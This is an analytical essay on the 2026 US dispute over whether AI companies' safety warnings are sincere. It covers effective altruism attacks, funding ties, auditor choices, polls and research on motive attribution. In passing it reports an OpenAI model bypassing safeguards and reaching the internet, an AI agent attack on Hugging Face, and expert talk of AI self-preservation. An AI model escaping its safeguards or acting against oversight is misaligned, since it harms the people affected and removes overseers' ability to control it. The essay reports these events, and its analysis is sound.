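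A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit what they sell so that each earns more. Amodei had raised the antitrust problem himself. Erick Erickson, in a column for Townhall, quotes him as writing that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions or at least enabled them. Erickson considers this the strongest evidence for Sacks's case. The quotation does show that Amodei wanted competitors to discuss their pace, but companies planning to cheat their customers would usually prefer to talk without officials in the room. The exception is when a government enforces the cartel for them, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for the airlines, so the important question is what the officials would be allowed to approve.

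Sacks's advice has the same legal problem. He told Amodei and Altman that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but antitrust law restricts agreements between leading competitors to withhold a product. Yet he condemned the request for permission to make such an agreement.

Each company could still slow down separately, but what it loses by doing so depends on what the others do. Suppose the leaders are four months ahead of their pursuers, roughly the gap Erickson gives between the best closed and open models. If only the leaders pause for six weeks, their lead shrinks to about two and a half months, whereas it stays at four if a law makes everyone pause. A company that cares only about its lead will therefore want the law, but so will a company that sincerely fears the technology, because a pause by the leaders alone might let someone less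 careful overtake them. Wanting a rule that binds everyone is therefore weak evidence for either motive.

Sacks wrote that the companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. They could fear that exposure only if such an attack were possible, so he concedes more than he may have intended. He added that after the Hugging Face attack it was simply good business to give up some power for reliability. If he is right, the companies have a selfish reason to make AI safer, but that is no reason for anyone else to object.

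The Blaze's *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026) quotes with approval Vance's one-line version of the argument: "If you’re building Frankenstein, stop!" This charge of inconsistency had some force that week. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed on 16 September that nobody had said which model the new caution would delay. Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards and reached the internet. By Sacks's test, one of the two companies had begun to go ahead.

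### Effective altruism as a target

In mid-September the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and it funds much AI safety work. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). He also likened arguments about extreme danger to the philosophy of a death cult, according to *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, World Journal's Chinese-language summary of a Washington Post article.

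Michael attributes the warnings to ideology rather than money, so he can accept that the people who give them are sincere. But the comparison with a death cult is odd, because these campaigners want to prevent deaths.

The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission", as Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

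The following week, a memo about effective altruism circulated inside the White House. It was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network, and called their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot". The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly connect any of them to Amodei.

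Effective altruism has historical ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that Time found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist who works at Anthropic. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. He and his sister Daniela have rejected the effective altruist label.

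The history has little bearing on the danger, because a person's beliefs about shrimp don't affect whether an AI agent can break out of a test. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* calls the popular versions of effective altruism and related movements absurd, and says the number of doomers who belong to them is a reason for pause. But it warns readers not to conclude from this that AI is fine.

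A movement's values matter when its members advise a government on how much to give up for safety. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive would value the rule at 8,000 lives, while someone who also counts a hundred trillion possible future people would value it at about 100 million and would give up far more to get it. An official advised by the second person should know that the advice counts possible future people.

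The assumption matters much less if the risk is as large as many of those warning about it believe. A rule that lowered the chance of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent would save 80 million people alive today in expectation. Someone could want that rule without caring about distant generations or shrimp. The disagreement is then about whether the risk is really 10 per cent, which the memo's list of strange beliefs cannot settle.

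Forlini suggests that effective altruism suited Trump's allies as an opponent because it was easy to caricature as an elite out of touch with the country. In a 2024 survey, about 70 per cent of its members leaned left, and most were young, white, male and highly educated. The movement also had critics on the left. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy gives very rich people a moral excuse for becoming richer. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that some of the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them. He also said that global health and development had for many years received much more of its money than AI had.

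### The money that connects the campaigners

DataRepublican recounts that after Coxon's post, right-wing influencers on X wondered whether the whole thing was a campaign, traced the funding of non-profits, and kept finding the label "effective altruism". They concentrated on Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. Both were early investors in Anthropic.

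Part of this is easy to confirm. Anthropic's own announcement from May 2021 names Tallinn as the leader of its first large funding round, of 124 million dollars, and lists Moskovitz among the other participants. Erickson's column says that Moskovitz led the round, which is wrong. (Erickson wrote that he had asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to pull the threads together, and that it had written nearly all of the column.)

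The grants are more interesting. According to amuseonx, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic vehicle associated with Tallinn, recommended these sums in 2025:

- 516,000 dollars for Encode, whose general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was among the first three people to repost Coxon with a comment.
- More than 2 million dollars for the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the three, leads.
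- 1.635 million dollars for the AI Policy Institute. The third person, Peter Wildeford, works for the AI Policy Network, so this grant alone doesn't show that Tallinn paid for Wildeford's work.

Erickson says that the three people run groups the fund supports, which overstates Calvin's role. Still, readers are entitled to know that Tallinn's fund did support at least two groups whose staff spread the post, and that he had also invested in the company Coxon left.

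The newsletter amuseonx infers from the money that the groups acted together, perhaps on Tallinn's behalf. Its main evidence is that the three reposts came within 15 minutes, from people who would have had to be watching an almost unused account unless they had coordinated. But it also reports that the Wall Street Journal had published the story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, so anyone who read it could have gone looking for him. The early story shows that Coxon had briefed a newspaper, and he may have told friends as well, but a sincere person who wanted a warning to be noticed would do the same. The newsletter admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

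Tallinn also began giving before he invested in Anthropic. He helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years earlier, so his shares cannot explain why he began to worry. They could influence which rules he favours now. But Coxon wanted a pause, which would hurt an investor in an AI company unless it hurt the company's rivals more.

Encode's conduct is better evidence than its grants of whether it was working for Anthropic's owners, and it suggests that Encode was not. That autumn somebody leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to Congress, and Encode's Calvin publicly criticised the company for it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in the newsletter thezvi, recounts the exchange. Calvin objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block dangerous systems. He also listed Anthropic's deals for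 500 billion dollars of computing power and its use of Claude to speed up AI research.

Sacks also called METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, "intertwined with Anthropic’s investors and staff". METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei had named it as the kind of group that should have permanent access to AI companies. The American Conservative says that Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, pays part of METR's costs. METR's own statement about its funding conflicts with this, so the claim needs confirmation from a grant record.

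| Alleged tie | What the evidence supports | What critics infer |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn and Anthropic | He led the 2021 funding round | He wants rules that protect his shares |
| Tallinn and the groups that spread Coxon's post | His fund supported at least two of them, according to amuseonx | The groups acted for him |
| Moskovitz and Anthropic | He took part in the round but did not lead it | Anthropic's owners pay for the campaign to regulate it |
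| Moskovitz and Coxon | Erickson's column reports a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022 | Coxon was serving a donor |
| METR and Anthropic | Both belong to a small community; the claim about Open Philanthropy is disputed | METR would judge Anthropic leniently |

The last inference deserves the most attention, because an evaluator's findings are of little use if people don't trust them. Even if METR took no money from Anthropic, it would depend on the company for access, and an evaluator that a company can shut out has a reason to soften its criticism. A law could reduce this problem by giving evaluators a right of access and letting the government appoint them.

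In August, Bannon and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden had both blamed the Trump administration's slow response to the summer's attacks on its ties to the tech industry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (2026). Technology companies and their executives had given more than 300 million dollars to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with him. Federal records show that 25 million of that came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife.

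The donations are on record, but inferring a motive from them is no safer here. If Brockman was paying to prevent regulation, he worked against that goal in November, when he and Altman publicly asked for limits on AI. Hindustan Times reports that officials also privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking rules. The ethics office had made his investment firm sell some of its AI holdings, but the firm still owned stakes in many AI start-ups. So Sacks had the same kind of conflict of interest that he saw in Anthropic's investors.

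### The accord and the choice of auditors

On 29 September Trump and the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Trump called the 308-word document "almost a constitution", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). The companies agreed to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their progress. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law". *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, from the newsletter thezvi, was more positive and counted the commitments to internal controls and to internal and external review as actual progress.

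Amodei signed too. Trump had invited him to a private dinner a few days earlier, and now said that "Dario has been fantastic", 15 days after the posts about a sick conspiracy. Trump had made the accusation on little evidence, and he evidently didn't need new evidence about motives to drop it, since Amodei's warnings hadn't changed in that time.

The suspicion of METR lasted longer and had a clearer effect. On his podcast that week, Sacks said that professional auditors, not non-governmental organisations, should oversee AI. World Journal reports that other technology figures allied with Trump wanted America's largest consulting firms to do the work. Soon after Sacks's post about METR, Anthropic had announced that the consulting firm Accenture would set up an outside evaluation team. The American Conservative puts the price at a billion dollars over five years.

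That is an average of 200 million dollars a year, paid directly by the company under inspection. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. If financial ties make an evaluator untrustworthy, they count more against Accenture, whose tie to Anthropic is far stronger than any that Sacks's allies have documented for METR. Financial auditing has long had this problem. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, earned about 52 million dollars from the energy company Enron in 2000 while approving accounts that hid its debts.

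There is still a reasonable case for professional auditors. They have inspected large companies before, they can hire quickly, and a scandal could ruin them, as Enron ruined Andersen. But accountants check books against detailed public standards, and nobody has agreed on comparable standards for judging whether an AI model is safe. The non-profits that Sacks wanted to exclude have much of the experience in testing for deception or escape. The two kinds of inspector could work together, and the government could pay both from a levy on the industry.

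A plan for an industry-funded regulator had reached the White House before the accord. According to Hindustan Times, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk of SpaceX told Trump about their concerns and stalled the plan. All three ran large companies that a regulator was unlikely to put out of business. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that giant companies as a group were seeking rules to protect themselves, though it doesn't show that the plan was good.

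On the first weekend of October, Trump put Sacks and Michael on his new Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The appointments gave two of the main accusers a say in the policy, though not necessarily control of it. Brad Carson, co-founder of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said Trump's allies were trying to discredit anyone who pushed for meaningful regulation.

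### The task force and the second request for rules

In November the task force met to discuss attacks by AI agents. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, citing Reuters, reports that members considered how to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to report such attacks. Michael, by then the task force's vice-chair, described progress on national standards under which developers would report safety incidents. The administration announced no mandatory rules.

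A month and a half after comparing the warnings with a death cult, Michael was helping to design a system for reporting accidents with AI. The people he attacked had long asked for such reporting, and SB 53 already required it in California. He could still coherently say that he had always accepted the danger of cyberattacks and rejected only the talk of extinction.

On 30 November the companies again asked for controls on AI. Amodei published a second part of his essay, two weeks after Anthropic went public. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, so that AI could not improve itself faster than people could check it. Hours later Altman and Brockman called for "limits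 on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's proposal for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

This time Anthropic specified its own delays. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted a trial 14-day wait before a new frontier model could help improve its successors. Amodei was asking Congress to impose a wait at least four times as long on everyone.

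Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, adding that the plan did not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses were building. The argument about fixed costs is sound, and it applies to audits and embedded evaluators as much as to licences. But it applies to these businesses only if the law covers their models. In September Amodei had asked for rules on frontier companies, and a bank that adapts a small model to read its mail would not be a frontier company.

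Some safety advocates would extend the rules to smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that these advocates have long worried about such models, especially those that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. If Congress included smaller models, many of the firms Sacks was defending would have to pay, and his objection would be much stronger. Exempting the models would spare those firms the cost but leave the models that worry these advocates uninspected.

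## What studies show about how motives are attributed

By late September 2026, each side in the dispute over "doomers" had figures that seemed to show the other was running an organised campaign. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had counted attacks on people who warn about AI. Parker Thayer, a researcher at the conservative Capital Research Center, had counted accounts that spread Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Psychologists have studied more carefully how people judge their opponents' motives, though mostly in disputes about war and party politics.

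### Johnston's count of the attacks

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law could replace new regulation. Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but each rose sharply right after Coxon resigned.

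Johnston concluded that much of the discussion came from an overlapping group of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and their political operatives. The group included Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and the political committee Leading the Future. He also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few people on the left who dismissed safety fears as hype.

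OpenAI subpoenaed Johnston in 2025, and his organisation exists to criticise AI companies, so readers have reason to check his choices. His most important choice was to select accounts because they were promoting the backlash. Suppose 2,000 accounts attacked safety advocates that month, and 100 of them had industry ties. A search that favours frequent posters might find 80 of those 100 but only 38 of the other 1,900. Industry accounts would then make up about two-thirds of the sample but only 5 per cent of the critics. Johnston could reply that a few prominent accounts reach far more people than hundreds of obscure ones, but he would have to count views as well as posts to show this.

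The rise after 8 September is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Coxon's thread had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, so posts of every kind about AI safety had probably multiplied. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 such posts were attacks in the week before and 1,500 out of 15,000 were attacks in the week after, the number of attacks would have risen fifteenfold while their share stayed at 10 per cent. Even a rising share would not prove coordination, because people who dislike a viral post may criticise it without being told to. Identical wording from supposedly separate accounts, or records of payment, would be much better evidence.

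The nine categories also mix attacks on people, such as calling effective altruism a cult, with policy arguments, such as the view that liability law is sufficient. This means that not all of the 10,000 posts attribute a motive. Any method of sorting so many posts, by hand or with AI tools, will also misclassify some jokes and quotations. Researchers usually check for this by having two people label the same sample independently and reporting how often they agree.

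Johnston writes that the accusation of running an influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". His data can't support "just as much", because he made no matching count of attacks by people who warn about AI. They do make such attacks. Senator Chris Van Hollen, for example, said that month that technology billionaires had backed Trump under "an implicit deal" giving them a free hand on AI, according to Common Dreams. Johnston himself attributes "less-than-pure motivations" to the accusers. A fair comparison would apply the same labels to posts from equally prominent accounts on both sides.

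The critics who mapped the safety movement had the same selection problem. DataRepublican went through more than 25 gigabytes of material on effective altruism, and nearly everyone in such a collection will have some connection to it. To find out how much of the concern comes from effective altruists, a researcher would have to start with everyone who called for a slowdown, including people like Steve Bannon, and then check how many have ties to effective altruism.

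An earlier investigation by Lorenz and Johnston, *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, raises a more serious concern about the industry's side. It linked Leading the Future to several sockpuppets, accounts whose operators pretend to be someone else. One, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI, a group tied to Leading the Future, filed its articles of incorporation. The account posted ordinary jokes until October, around the time the group began campaigning publicly, and then turned to AI. A supposed AI sceptic named "Jonathan Doomer" began posting about AI on the same day, and the two accounts argued with each other.

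The matching dates suggest a link, though coincidences are easy to find among millions of accounts. If the link is real, it matters more than the open posting by Andreessen Horowitz. Readers who know that an investment firm wrote a post can allow for its interest, but they can't when the author pretends to be a stranger telling jokes.

### Thayer's sample of reposts

The day after Coxon resigned, Thayer alleged on X that a public-relations operation was behind Coxon's post (Bolt, 2026, *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*). Erick Erickson's Townhall column gives Thayer's best-known figure, that 76 per cent of 3,500 accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign. The column does not explain how Thayer chose the accounts or determined where they were.

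The figure sounds suspicious only if most reposts would normally come from Americans. Twitter's last quarterly report before Elon Musk bought it covered the spring of 2022 and listed 237.8 million daily users, 41.5 million of them in the United States. About 83 per cent of users were outside the United States, a larger share than in Thayer's sample. An English-language post about American companies probably attracts more Americans than the average post does, so the right baseline is likely to be lower than 83 per cent, but it could easily be close to 76 per cent.

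The best baseline would be the foreign share of reposts for other English-language posts about AI that reached a similar number of people at a similar hour. Coxon posted at 8.04 pm Eastern time, according to amuseonx, when most of Europe was asleep and East Asia was starting its day, so accounts sampled in the first hour could differ a lot from those sampled over a week. Coxon's result is ordinary if comparable posts get 70 to 80 per cent of their reposts from abroad. If they get 40 per cent, it needs an explanation, and his past fellowship at Newspeak House in London might be part of it.

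A larger sample would not solve this. If Thayer picked the 3,500 accounts at random, the margin of error is only about 1.4 percentage points in either direction.

One comparison is with Nick Fuentes, an American far-right commentator. Capitalism Magazine's *From America Last* (2026) reports that in the months before September 2025, roughly half of the reposts of his most viral posts came from foreign accounts. That is well below 76 per cent, but Fuentes is known mainly for American politics, while Coxon was warning about a danger to people everywhere.

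The same article gives a more useful measure. In a sample of 20 of Fuentes's posts, 61 per cent of the reposts in the first half hour came from accounts that had reposted several of the 20 equally fast. Devoted followers might explain some of this, but such a pattern could reveal coordination. Coxon's account had almost no history, so an investigator would have to check whether the accounts that reposted him first had also quickly reposted other warnings about AI.

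An account's apparent location can be wrong too. X began displaying accounts' locations in November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported errors, including a label that placed the American YouTuber Hank Green in Japan. People who created an account while travelling, or who use a VPN (a service that can hide a user's location), may also be shown in the wrong country.

Even a correct label shows only that an account is foreign, not that it is fake or that a government controls it. Renée DiResta, who used to analyse influence campaigns at Stanford, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* (Agents of Influence) that platforms can see login patterns and device information that outsiders cannot. This evidence might show that a network operated from China, but it did not always establish who ran the network, whether the Chinese government directed it, or whether it accomplished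 anything.

Her example was X's claim to have found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* points out that X published nothing about how many people those 200 accounts reached. X's evidence was still better than Thayer's, because the company had at least investigated whether the accounts were authentic.

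Thayer also timed the first posts that quoted Coxon's post with a comment. The first three came from the advocates whose funding critics had traced to Jaan Tallinn, and amuseonx adds that the fourteenth came from someone who worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving. amuseonx does not identify the ten people in between. If none of them worked in the field, 4 of the first 14 people did, which is unsurprising for a post about AI safety.

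Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, found more direct evidence of organisation in an email it reviewed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. In the email, the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September, the day after he resigned. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when asked on Fox News whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign. Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

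If the report is accurate, Coxon's answer was at best incomplete. That makes him a less credible witness, which matters because his warning depended heavily on his word. But help with interviews doesn't show that the firm planned the resignation or that Coxon didn't believe what he said. Hiring the firm also doesn't show that someone belongs to a particular movement, since its clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who disagree deeply about AI's dangers. Pirate Wires did not dispute Coxon's claims about the risk.

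### What the polls measured

Neither count can show whether the public believed the accusations. Several polls asked Americans about AI that autumn. The Straits Times reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and CBS News reported a CBS poll in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Common Dreams reported a Politico poll, and Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported one by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago.

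| Poll | Date | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Mid-September | 63% said AI could destroy humanity one day; 48% favoured pausing more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing |
| CBS News | 18 September | Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people; Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 September | 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm; 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% bad |
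| AP-NORC | 8 October | 64% thought AI was developing too fast |

None of these findings concerns why companies or researchers warn about AI. The Reuters/Ipsos poll, which dealt with trust, came closest. Many respondents doubted that AI companies could regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. But people can doubt that a company can regulate itself whether or not they think its warnings are honest.

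The 73 per cent therefore do not all believe the companies are sincere. One person may worry because Dario Amodei's essay was convincing. Another may think Amodei wants to raise Anthropic's share price, and worry that such a person is building powerful AI. Both would give Reuters/Ipsos the same answer. A third might find Amodei sincere but mistaken, and not worry. The poll also found that 69 per cent had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, which measures attention.

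A pollster could distinguish these people by asking why they think some heads of AI companies call the technology dangerous, with possible answers such as that the executives believe it, want to shut out competitors or want to attract investors. The same poll should ask why other heads of AI companies play the danger down. If respondents mainly suspect whichever group they disagree with, their answers will be better evidence of their own views than of the executives' motives.

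In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi quotes the pollster David Shor's finding that 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues in importance to voters. Many people evidently saw AI as a possible threat without giving it much political weight, so they may not have thought much about anyone's motives either.

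### Why opponents' motives look worse

In the 1990s the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described what they called naive realism. People tend to think they see the world as it is, so they expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them. When someone disagrees, they suspect the person is uninformed, irrational or biased by ideology or self-interest. Critics who call AI safety concerns defeatist attribute them to irrational gloom, while those who call them a pretext attribute them to self-interest or ideology.

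In a 2005 study, Glenn Reeder, John Pryor and colleagues asked Americans and Canadians about President Bush's motives for going to war in Iraq. People who opposed the war attributed more selfish motives to him than its supporters did. The researchers found a similar pattern in disputes over abortion and same-sex marriage, where people thought worse of the motives of those who disagreed with them.

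Some people may have thought badly of Bush because they opposed the war, while others may have opposed it because they already thought he wanted oil. The surveys do not show which came first, or what Bush's motives were. But if each side in a dispute believes the other has worse motives, at least one of them must be wrong, and the similar pattern across three subjects suggests that disagreement contributes to the suspicion.

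In five studies published in 2014, Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges asked 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians how far each side in their conflict was motivated by love of its own group and how far by hatred of the other. Participants attributed their own side's conduct more to love and their opponents' conduct more to hatred, a pattern the researchers called the motive attribution asymmetry. Among Israelis, those who showed a stronger asymmetry were more likely to hold attitudes that make a conflict harder to settle.

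To test a remedy, the researchers in the last study offered Democrats and Republicans money for accurately judging the other party's motives, and the asymmetry shrank. People may therefore hold a fairer view of their opponents than they usually express, or be able to form one when they have a reason to. But nobody can observe a party's motives directly, so researchers have to compare such judgements with something like its members' own reports, which may be flattering.

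People in the AI debate are usually accused of acting for money, rather than out of love or hatred. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner found in 1998 that people overestimate how strongly self-interest affects others. In one of their studies, students expected a payment of 15 dollars to nearly double the share of their fellow students willing to give blood, but it raised the share who said they would by only about 10 percentage points. People may make the same mistake when they learn that a safety researcher's salary depends on grants, or that a sceptic owns shares in an AI company.

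Financial interests do sometimes affect what people conclude. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane in 2017 and found that those sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Suspicion of financial motives is therefore a reasonable starting point, but psychological research suggests that people are likely to take it too far, especially against opponents.

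### What an attack on a scientist does to a claim

In 2018, Ralph Barnes and colleagues tested whether attacking a scientist changes people's attitudes towards the scientist's claims. In two experiments, 439 college students and then 199 adults read scientific claims and rated their attitudes towards them. Each claim came with an attack on its evidence, on the scientist who made it, or on both. Attacks on the scientist could influence people about as much as attacks on the evidence. Alleging a conflict of interest also seemed to do as much damage as alleging fraud.

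Some of that reaction makes sense, because the participants had to take the scientist's word for most of what they read. Treating a conflict of interest like fraud is harder to justify. Invented data shouldn't change a reader's estimate, but a study by a scientist with a financial interest should usually still count as some evidence. If the interest only reduces the study's likelihood ratio from 4 to 3, a reader who gave the claim a 20% chance of being true should raise that to about 43% instead of 50%.

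A reader would have to believe that an interest in the result makes a study worthless to justify staying at 0.2. The review of medical research doesn't support that belief, since sponsorship changed the rate of favourable conclusions by about a third. However, the experiments don't prove that the two accusations are exactly equal, because a few hundred people may be too few to detect a modest difference between them.

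Barnes's participants also read accusations with no reply from the scientist. In the AI debate, a reply usually follows within hours, as it did when Anthropic answered Sacks. An experiment that included such replies could show how much of the damage they repair.

### Whether the results apply to AI

Most experimental studies of the AI debate, including Hoes and Gilardi's work on distraction and Trippenbach and colleagues' comparison of messages, did not measure what motives participants attributed to the speakers. Johnston's count is more relevant but covers only one side.

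Naive realism probably applies well to disputes about AI, because it depends on people's confidence in their own judgement, whatever the subject. But Reeder's later surveys concerned people who took a position on abortion or marriage, most of whom had no money at stake. Amodei and Andreessen have money at stake in AI, so more of the suspicion about them may be justified.

The findings about Israelis and Palestinians are harder to apply to the AI debate, where the camps are newer and overlap more. Bannon and Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted similar things in September 2026. But Trump had started to describe the warnings about AI as a Democratic plot, and people who come to see AI as a partisan issue will probably judge each other's motives the way Democrats and Republicans already do.

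The results on attacks against scientists should apply best to warnings that rest on one person's word, as Coxon's largely did. They apply less well to concern about AI risk in general, because someone who stopped trusting Coxon could still be worried by the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had acknowledged. This may help explain why 64 per cent of Americans still thought AI was developing too fast after a month of accusations. But without a comparable group that had not heard the accusations, nobody can tell whether they lowered the figure.

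Two studies suggest that people can disagree about AI risk for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw it as an agent people cannot control. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity may have caused their lack of concern, or they may have had less reason to read about a danger they doubted.

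In a project it reported in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, who worked for weeks to find out why they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved far towards the other, and their estimates remained more than a hundredfold apart. Some of the specialists had careers in AI safety, a stake that could have influenced them, but most of the forecasters had no obvious stake in either answer and had heard the other side's best arguments directly.

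## Whether the warnings fit the motives ascribed to them

The fullest reply to the pretext charge is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published on 15 October 2026. He called the hype claim, the distraction claim and the accusation of regulatory capture all "clearly false". His reasons were that AI experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside them, that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real.

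Alexander is not a neutral judge. He is one of the best-known writers in the rationalist community, which formed online around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and worried about AI long before most people did. He also helped Daniel Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may destroy humanity. But most of his evidence is public, so readers can check it themselves.

### Researchers outside the companies

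Alexander's main evidence for his first argument is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent replied. The analysis covers the 1,580 who remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, when the answers were well over a year old.

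In one question, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, double the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across this and two slightly different versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. The wording covers more than extinction, so these figures could include respondents who expect people to survive under the permanent control of machines.

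Nine out of ten people who received the invitation did not answer, and they may think differently from those who did. If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 34 per cent instead of 51. If they were three times as likely to reply, it would be about 26 per cent, which is still some 5,000 of the people invited.

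Self-selection can badly distort such answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to a version of the same question. AI researchers had given 5 per cent in 2023.

AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting an audience like that. In its *FAQ* on the 2023 survey, the lead author says that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that AI Impacts paid participants. She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 per cent, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced that figure. She has an interest in defending her own survey, but this comparison is a good check.

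Sceptics may still have stayed away. She knows of a few researchers who declined because of their opinions, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the questions. The answers could also be biased towards optimism, because people who make a career of AI may be unusually optimistic about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with their sensitivity to wording. As an example of that sensitivity, AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the date for automating every occupation at 2098.

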